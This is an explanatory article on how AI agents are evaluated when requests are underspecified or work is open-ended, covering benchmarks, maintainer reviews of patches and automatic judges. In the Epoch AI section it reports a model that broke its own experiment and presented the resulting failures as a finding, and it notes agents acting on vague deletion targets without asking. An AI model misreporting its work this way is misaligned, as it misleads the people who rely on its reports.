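An agent that misunderstands a request may only waste some time, but it can also do lasting damage, for example by deleting the wrong database. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced UnderSpecBench, which has 69 families of system-administration tasks. Each family is based on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the behaviour of a real tool.

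Every family has 32 versions of the request, which combine four levels of clarity about the intended action, four levels of clarity about its target, and two levels of how far a mistake would spread. Descriptions of the target range from a unique name to a vague phrase like "the old one", which fits several objects. A program compares the system before and after each run to check whether the agent changed the right object, a wrong one, or more than it needed to.

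| | Clearest target | Vaguest target |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the agent acted | 71% | 60% |
| Correct actions, as a share of those runs | 67.9% | 8.6% |
| Correct actions, as a share of all runs | about 48% | about 5% |

The middle row's results for vague targets were almost bound to be poor, because even the best guess is usually wrong when five branches fit the description of the one to delete. The share of runs in which agents still acted, 60%, is more informative. Agents were no more cautious when a mistake would have spread further, acting in 64% of those runs and 65.5% of the others.

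Unclear intent did less harm than an unclear target. Among the runs in which agents acted, the share of correct actions fell from 51% with the clearest intent to 29% with the vaguest. The vaguer versions also add hints that the system is in live use, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of missing information. The figures for the clearest target average over every level of intent, so they aren't results for a fully specified request.

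### Asking for what is missing

A good assistant asks for essential details missing from a request. In Pu and colleagues' study, models could question a simulated user, a language model that had the original request and answered only questions about the deleted details. The answers could restore nearly all of the lost performance. When the details deleted from SWE-Bench Pro requests were outcome-critical, GPT-5.2 solved none of the reduced requests alone and 71% when it could ask the user, compared with 72% of the full requests. On TheAgentCompany's tasks, it asked questions in 87% of runs but gained only 6.5 points. Gemini 3 Flash never asked on SWE-Bench Pro.

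These gains would probably be smaller in an office. The simulated user always had the answer and gave it when asked, whereas a person may mind being asked, or may have left a detail out because they hadn't thought about it.

Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of answers without giving any. If an agent asked a question, they replaced its result with the same agent's average on the full request:

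estimated success = average of (1 − C) × J + C × F

For each run, C is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it didn't, J is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and F is the agent's success rate on the full request. If an agent asks in 30% of runs, fails all of those and has an F of 80%, its estimated success rate rises by 24 percentage points. That is close to the result for missing goals. The calculation assumes that the answer to the agent's question restores everything the full request contained. It also ignores any rule the agent broke before it asked.

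The estimated gains were small elsewhere mainly because agents seldom asked questions. Even with no goal, they asked in less than a third of runs. Huang and colleagues looked more closely at GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness. In 112 of its runs with a missing goal, it broke no rules but didn't finish. It asked no question in 57 of these, so an agent that stops isn't necessarily waiting for an answer.

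How often an agent asks also depends on the harness it runs in. In Ji and colleagues' study, Codex-5.1-mini asked in 32% of runs in the Codex harness but only 10.5% in OpenCode. They suggest that the Codex harness makes asking an obvious option, though they didn't test this. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38% and 44.5% of runs in its two harnesses, and DeepSeek V4 in fewer than 2%. Ji and colleagues didn't answer the agents' questions, so their results can't show how much answers would have helped.

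The model's instructions also affect how many questions it asks and how much it gains from asking. Pu and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on MCP-Atlas 300 times, and it asked 186 questions. When they told it that the user was very busy, it asked 124, and the gain in its partial score from being able to ask the user fell from 23 points to 17. When they told it that the user was waiting to help, it asked 266, but the gain rose only to 26 points.

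An agent that asks for clarification on every request would score perfectly on a test containing only incomplete ones, so evaluators also need to include complete requests. *CLEAT* (2026), which trains an agent to ask useful questions, reports results for both kinds of test. Its agent asked about 85.6% of vague instructions. When the test also included complete instructions, the agent was right about whether to ask in 84% of cases.

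*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) separates the value of asking from the harm done by missing information. Five models attempt the full task, a damaged version in which they can ask questions, and the same damaged version in which they cannot. An agent that asks about the missing requirement receives the full task. Comparing results on the two damaged versions shows how much the chance to ask helps. In some of the failures the researchers inspected, the agent put an object in the wrong box without asking for the missing sorting rule.

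### Writing the specification itself

An evaluator can also ask the model to write a specification instead of removing part of one. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) gave models 581 competitive programming problems in ordinary English and asked them to write a formal specification for each, which is a set of logical conditions that define the valid inputs and the correct outputs. A program called a verifier can then prove that code meets those conditions, but the proof is of little use if the conditions are wrong.

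The tests checked whether each specification accepted valid inputs and correct outputs and rejected invalid and incorrect ones. Competitors had written many of the test cases to break one another's programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed every test on 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%. Performance fell as difficulty rose, but Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 10% of the problems even in the easiest group.

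One problem asks for pairs of numbers with no common factor greater than 1. GPT-5.3-Codex's specification required only that the two numbers in a pair not both be even, so it accepted 3 and 6, which share the factor 3. A verifier using this specification could have certified a faulty program.

To test whether GPT-5.3-Codex had misunderstood the problems, the researchers then had it solve 187 of them as ordinary Python programming tasks. These were problems for which the model had written a wrong specification and every input had exactly one correct output. It solved 153 (82%), so in most cases it could solve the problem but couldn't state precisely what counted as a correct solution.

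Some of this gap may have other causes. Python is far more common than Verus, the language of the specifications, and 54 of GPT-5.3-Codex's 245 wrong specifications didn't compile. Solutions to old competition problems are also widely available online, so the model may have remembered some of them. And a specification has to reject invalid inputs, which a competition program never receives. The comparison also leaves out the model's Python results on the problems it specified correctly, so it isn't clear whether the model was any worse at programming the ones it specified wrongly.

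### The answer nobody mentioned

Removing information from a request doesn't change the answer needed to pass the test. In one of Huang and colleagues' tasks, the full request is for the number of lines in a file. In the version with an ambiguous goal, the request is "Pick a suitable summary of the workspace input file", but the test still accepts only the number of lines. An agent that writes two clear sentences about the file's contents fails, although many people would prefer that summary.

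The hidden answer is a fair standard when the person needs one particular thing, such as deleting one branch and no other, but a poor one when many results would have satisfied them. Someone who asks for a blue heading without giving a colour code may like any of a dozen blues. Ji and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their test, which accepts only one safe action per task even though an agent may occasionally choose a different one that is just as defensible.

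Removing information from a specified task measures how well an agent notices the gap and recovers what the requester intended, by looking for it, guessing or asking. It can't measure how well the agent chooses among many good answers when nobody had a particular one in mind, as in a request for a logo or a speech, so somebody has to judge those results.

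## Judging open-ended work

Removing information changes the request but not the test. A second method grades the same piece of work twice, once with an automatic check and once by whether a competent person would accept it. If a shop asks for a 200-word description of a bicycle, a program can count the words and look for the price, but the shopkeeper has to decide whether to publish the text. Both grades are for the same text, so a difference between them can't come from the subject, the length of the task or the model's luck on that attempt.

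Suppose a model writes 100 descriptions, with these results:

| | Shopkeeper accepts | Shopkeeper rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the check | 35 | 25 |
| Fails the check | 5 | 35 |

The check passes 60 descriptions and the shopkeeper accepts 40, a gap of 20 points. But they disagree on 30 descriptions, because 25 bad ones passed the check and five good ones failed it, perhaps for having 201 words. The gap is smaller than 25 because the five good ones that failed offset five of the bad ones that passed. It is a good estimate of what the check leaves out only if the check rarely rejects good work.

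### Code that passes its tests

METR's *Research Update* (2025) applied double grading to an agent's attempts at 18 requested changes to two large open-source projects. The projects' developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each change, with an average of 1.3 hours. The automatic check used the original developer's tests. The agent, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, worked without seeing those tests, and METR threw out attempts in which the agent had found the developer's solution online.

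The agent passed the tests in 38% of its attempts, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR then read 15 of its proposed code changes and judged that none was ready to merge into the project without substantial extra work.

| Fault | 11 patches that failed the tests | 4 patches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
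| Formatting errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Except for those in the first row, the faults were about as common in patches that passed the tests as in those that failed, so the test results were little help in predicting them. But only four of the reviewed patches had passed. Even if half of all passing patches were fit to merge, there would be a 1 in 16 chance that all four were rejected.

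A rejected patch can also be nearly finished. METR estimated, very roughly, that a person would need 26 minutes to repair a patch that had passed the tests, about a third of the time the original change took. Many of the faults are easy to fix once somebody points them out, so part of the gap may come from requirements the agent could have met if the request had stressed them. Researchers could test this by adding a project's documentation rules to the request and grading the new patches the same way.

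### Asking the people who decide

The reviewers in the 2025 study didn't run the projects whose standards they applied. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project. (A PR, or pull request, is a patch submitted for their approval.) The maintainers work on three of the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real requests for software changes with automatic tests. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR didn't tell them which patches came from a model.

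Most of the 296 patches had passed the tests, and in the main analysis METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed. That assumption could be wrong for some patches because, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains, developers write tests to validate one particular change, so the tests can be too strict for a different solution that is just as good. But when the maintainers looked at 31 failing patches for 27 requests, they found only one request for which the tests had rejected valid work.

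The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human developers that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% gets an adjusted rate of 50%. Acceptance was on average 35 points below the test results before this adjustment and 24 points below after it. After the adjustment, about half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

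Dividing by 68% assumes that maintainers reject good patches by models as often as good patches by people, and that they never accept bad ones. If they accepted 68% of good patches and 10% of bad ones, an acceptance rate of 34% would mean that 41% of the model's patches were good, not 50%. The 68% is also uncertain, because with 47 patches the margin of error is about 13 points. Dividing 34% by a baseline of 55% gives 62%, and dividing it by a baseline of 81% gives 42%.

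The maintainers also rated how close each patch was to being ready to merge, a measure that depends less on their final yes-or-no decision. About 85% of the human patches were rated at least 80% of the way there. When METR counted patches at or above that level as successes, the models' scores were still about half their test results. The maintainers' fussiness about final details therefore can't explain most of the gap.

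The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. It was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, so pytest may have higher standards or just a stricter reviewer. Scikit-learn had two, but they reviewed different patches, so the results don't show how often two maintainers would agree about the same patch.

### Why maintainers said no

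The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the patch didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Only poor quality is clearly outside what tests are for. In the other two cases, the tests had missed a fault in how the program works.

The reasons for rejection also show progress that is not visible in the acceptance rate. Claude Opus 4's patches were accepted barely more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but far more of its attempts passed the tests and failed only on code quality. From Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, most of the improvement was in code quality. GPT-5 was considerably weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

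METR does not conclude that the models could not write acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt, whereas a developer usually gets comments and tries again. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the rejections. The newest of the five models is more than a year old. The gap seemed to be growing by about 10 points a year, but by only 4 points, with a very wide margin of error, when METR included only models that were the best at their release.

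### Office work without an answer key

Nobody has written tests for much office work, so people have to do all the grading. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes such an evaluation, which Epoch AI ran on its own work. According to Epoch AI, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got roughly the background that a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt per task and no human help.

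The researchers listed the standards they apply to employees as criteria and graded the results against them. In October 2026 the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, but Epoch AI would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. Work can meet most of the criteria and still be unacceptable because every part must be right, as with a bundle of sums that counts as one item.

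Failing one criterion can also matter more than its share of the score. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. The report would have misled readers who trusted it, no matter how many other criteria it met.

The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. When Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch AI's style and asked to design a graphic, it included too much information, while a human designer made a simple chart. The difference in performance between the two kinds of task fits the idea that open-endedness itself makes tasks harder, but designing a graphic and analysing data also require different skills.

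The next round included the successors to both leading models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On the research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and struggle to pick out the most important findings.

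Two models that tie on the index may therefore not tie at Epoch AI's work. It is less clear whether the 17-point lead would carry over to another office. On a set of 11 tasks like October's, a model could get that lead by scoring 62 points more on three tasks and the same on the other eight. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology, but call it bad at software engineering. The choice of tasks implicitly weights the average, as the difficulty mix does.

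Hong and colleagues also removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Removing it makes sense for finding out what models still can't do, but it lowers the average score. An estimate of the share of Epoch AI's work that a model can take over has to include the removed task.

### Why GDPval and the Remote Labor Index disagree

Two larger tests of professional work use almost the same definition of success: graders judge the model's result to be at least as good as a professional's. In the first results, both from 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in 47.6% of comparisons on GDPval, the test of 44 occupations, but the best agent on the Remote Labor Index succeeded on only 2.5% of projects.

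According to One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work*, experts with an average of 14 years' experience designed the GDPval tasks, and other experts carried them out. A third group compared the results without knowing which came from a model, spending about an hour on each. The human experts won narrowly overall, but the margin varied greatly between industries.

The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already done. The projects come from 358 freelancers and are worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives several examples. One client wanted an engagement ring redesigned around a stone of a different cut, with a 3D model and realistic pictures in two colours of gold. Another wanted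 a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company, timed to a recorded voice.

The kind of work probably explains much of the difference. Many GDPval tasks, in fields such as finance and law, call for a document or spreadsheet, which a language model can produce directly. The freelance projects include animation, architecture and audio work, which requires specialised graphical programs that agents still operate poorly. Bing Liu, director of research at Scale AI, which helped develop the index, told Tech Brew (2025) that agents also struggled with long tasks and with ambiguous requirements in a client's brief. GDPval's requests, by contrast, supply the full context.

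A freelance project also often has several parts, and one bad part can spoil it. One architecture client, for example, asked for a floor plan with dimensions, several furniture layouts and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. Tech Brew also mentions cruder failures, such as corrupt or empty files and partly followed instructions. Nobody has varied these features one at a time, so we don't know how much each contributes to the difference.

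By mid-2026 the best score on the Remote Labor Index had risen to 15.8% (38 of 240 projects), achieved by Claude Fable 5. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Fable 5's lead is too large to be chance, but the other two differ by only five projects. Part of the rise since 2025 comes from a better setup. The newer agents had a full desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised each result until it accepted the work or the budget ran out. The budget was $150 per project for Fable 5, which costs more to run, and $50 for the others.

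These percentages don't measure the share of jobs that AI could take over. Epoch AI argued in February 2026 that the tasks in such benchmarks are too self-contained to indicate full automation, even if progress on them correlates with economic usefulness.

### Models as graders

People are slow and expensive graders, so developers would like models to take over. The Center for AI Safety built an automatic judge for the Remote Labor Index. The judge is an agent that opens the human's and the model's results and decides whether a client would accept the model's version. The researchers adjusted its strictness until it accepted about 3% of the work of four earlier agents, about the same share as human graders had. They then used it on two newer models.

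| | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automatic judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier agents | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, so researchers could use it to tell whether a new model is better than an old one. However, its percentages were two to three times too high. The agreement in the first row doesn't show that the judge was accurate, because the researchers had set its strictness to produce that agreement.

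GPT-5.5's work on the bathroom project suggests what went wrong. It included an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model was crude and untextured. A grader has to open the 3D file in the right program to notice this, and agents are bad at operating such programs. The Center for AI Safety concludes that a model used as a judge has the same weaknesses as the models it grades. Newer models may also have become better at making work look finished, which would mislead a judge that learned how strict to be from clumsier work.

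The automatic grader for GDPval has a milder version of the problem. It agrees with human experts about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agree with each other. Hong reports that in Epoch AI's November test, models preferred their own output to better human work, so when a model grades itself, its errors probably favor its own work.

Lenient grading can flatten a performance curve as well as raise it. Suppose people would accept 50% of a model's easy work, 25% of its medium work and 5% of its hard work. If an automatic judge accepts all of that work and a fifth of the rest, the acceptance rates become 60%, 40% and 24%. The drop from easy to hard shrinks from 45 points to 36 because the hard level has the most bad work for the judge to accept.

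### Choosing between research proposals

Judging is even harder when the work is an idea nobody has tried. Suppose a model is asked to choose the better research proposal in each of 100 pairs, and an evaluator compares its choices with an expert panel's. The model agrees with the panel 60% of the time. Other experts who judge the same pairs agree with the panel 80% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

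People reach only 80%, so 100% isn't a realistic target. The model's 60% is a third of the way from guessing (50%) to the human level. But with 100 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points, so the model may be hardly better than guessing.

A guesser would score between about 40% and 60% on 100 pairs, so a score of 47% from a second model wouldn't mean its judgement was consistently bad. The experts' labels are also judgements rather than research results. If a model and the experts disagree about a proposal, only doing the research could show who was right, and even then a good idea may fail through bad luck.

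### Crossing difficulty with openness

In existing tests, a low score on open-ended tasks may also reflect their length, subject or tools. The evidence on length is mixed. METR's time horizons show that models succeed less often on software tasks that take people longer, but on the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that the success rate was flat or rose slightly with the time a professional had needed. The models failed at transcribing music, which is quick for a skilled person, but finished some digital art that takes a person hours.

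That flat curve is weaker evidence than it looks because the scores are so close to zero. Opus 4.8 succeeded on 20 of the 240 projects. If the projects were divided into four equal groups by length, it would have about five successes per group, a success rate of 8% with a margin of error of 7 points either way. A moderate fall in the success rate on longer projects could easily go unnoticed.

To separate difficulty from openness, an evaluator would have to vary both within the same set of jobs. The specified version of one job might be "Make a bar chart of 2025 sales by region, largest first, in the company's colours." The open-ended version might be "Make a chart for the board that shows how the regions did in 2025." The data and software are the same, but in the second version the model has to decide what the board needs to see. The evaluator would write both versions for jobs at several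 difficulty levels, set by how long people take to do the specified version. At least two people would then grade every result without knowing who made it, including some human work for each version at each level.

The results might look like this hypothetical example:

| Share of results that people accept | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specified version | 95% | 80% | 50% |
| Open-ended version | 85% | 55% | 23% |
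| Difference | 10 points | 25 points | 27 points |

The open-ended version is 1.2 units harder at every level under the logistic formula. The difference in percentage points is small at the easy level only because both rates are near the ceiling, so it doesn't show that openness adds more difficulty to harder jobs. If the model's rate on open-ended hard jobs were 5% instead of 23%, the shift there would be 2.9 units, and openness would add more difficulty to harder jobs.

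No published study seems to have used this design. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that agents did worse on messier tasks, but those tasks weren't looser versions of the cleaner ones. The studies that removed information from requests kept the task the same but didn't compare the effect across difficulty levels.

The nearest thing is an appendix to the maintainer study, in which METR fitted success against human working time twice, once for each way of grading. These are the resulting 50% time horizons:

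| Model | Automatic tests | Maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The ranking of the models depends on the grader. GPT-5 ranks second by the tests but ties for last by the maintainers. The sevenfold and larger gaps probably overstate the difference, because the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches and METR mentions no adjustment for this. If METR made none, a model had to do about three quarters as well as the human developers to reach 50%. SWE-bench also records working times only in broad ranges, and it has so few long tasks that some of the horizons are extrapolations.

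This appendix compares grading methods at each difficulty level, but every model answered the same request, so it can't show how much a more open request would have lowered performance. Varying the request as well would take a lot of grading. With 100 jobs at each of three levels, two versions of each job and two graders per result, evaluating one model would take 1,200 gradings. If each took an hour, as in GDPval, one person would need more than half a year of full-time work, not counting any grading of the human work.
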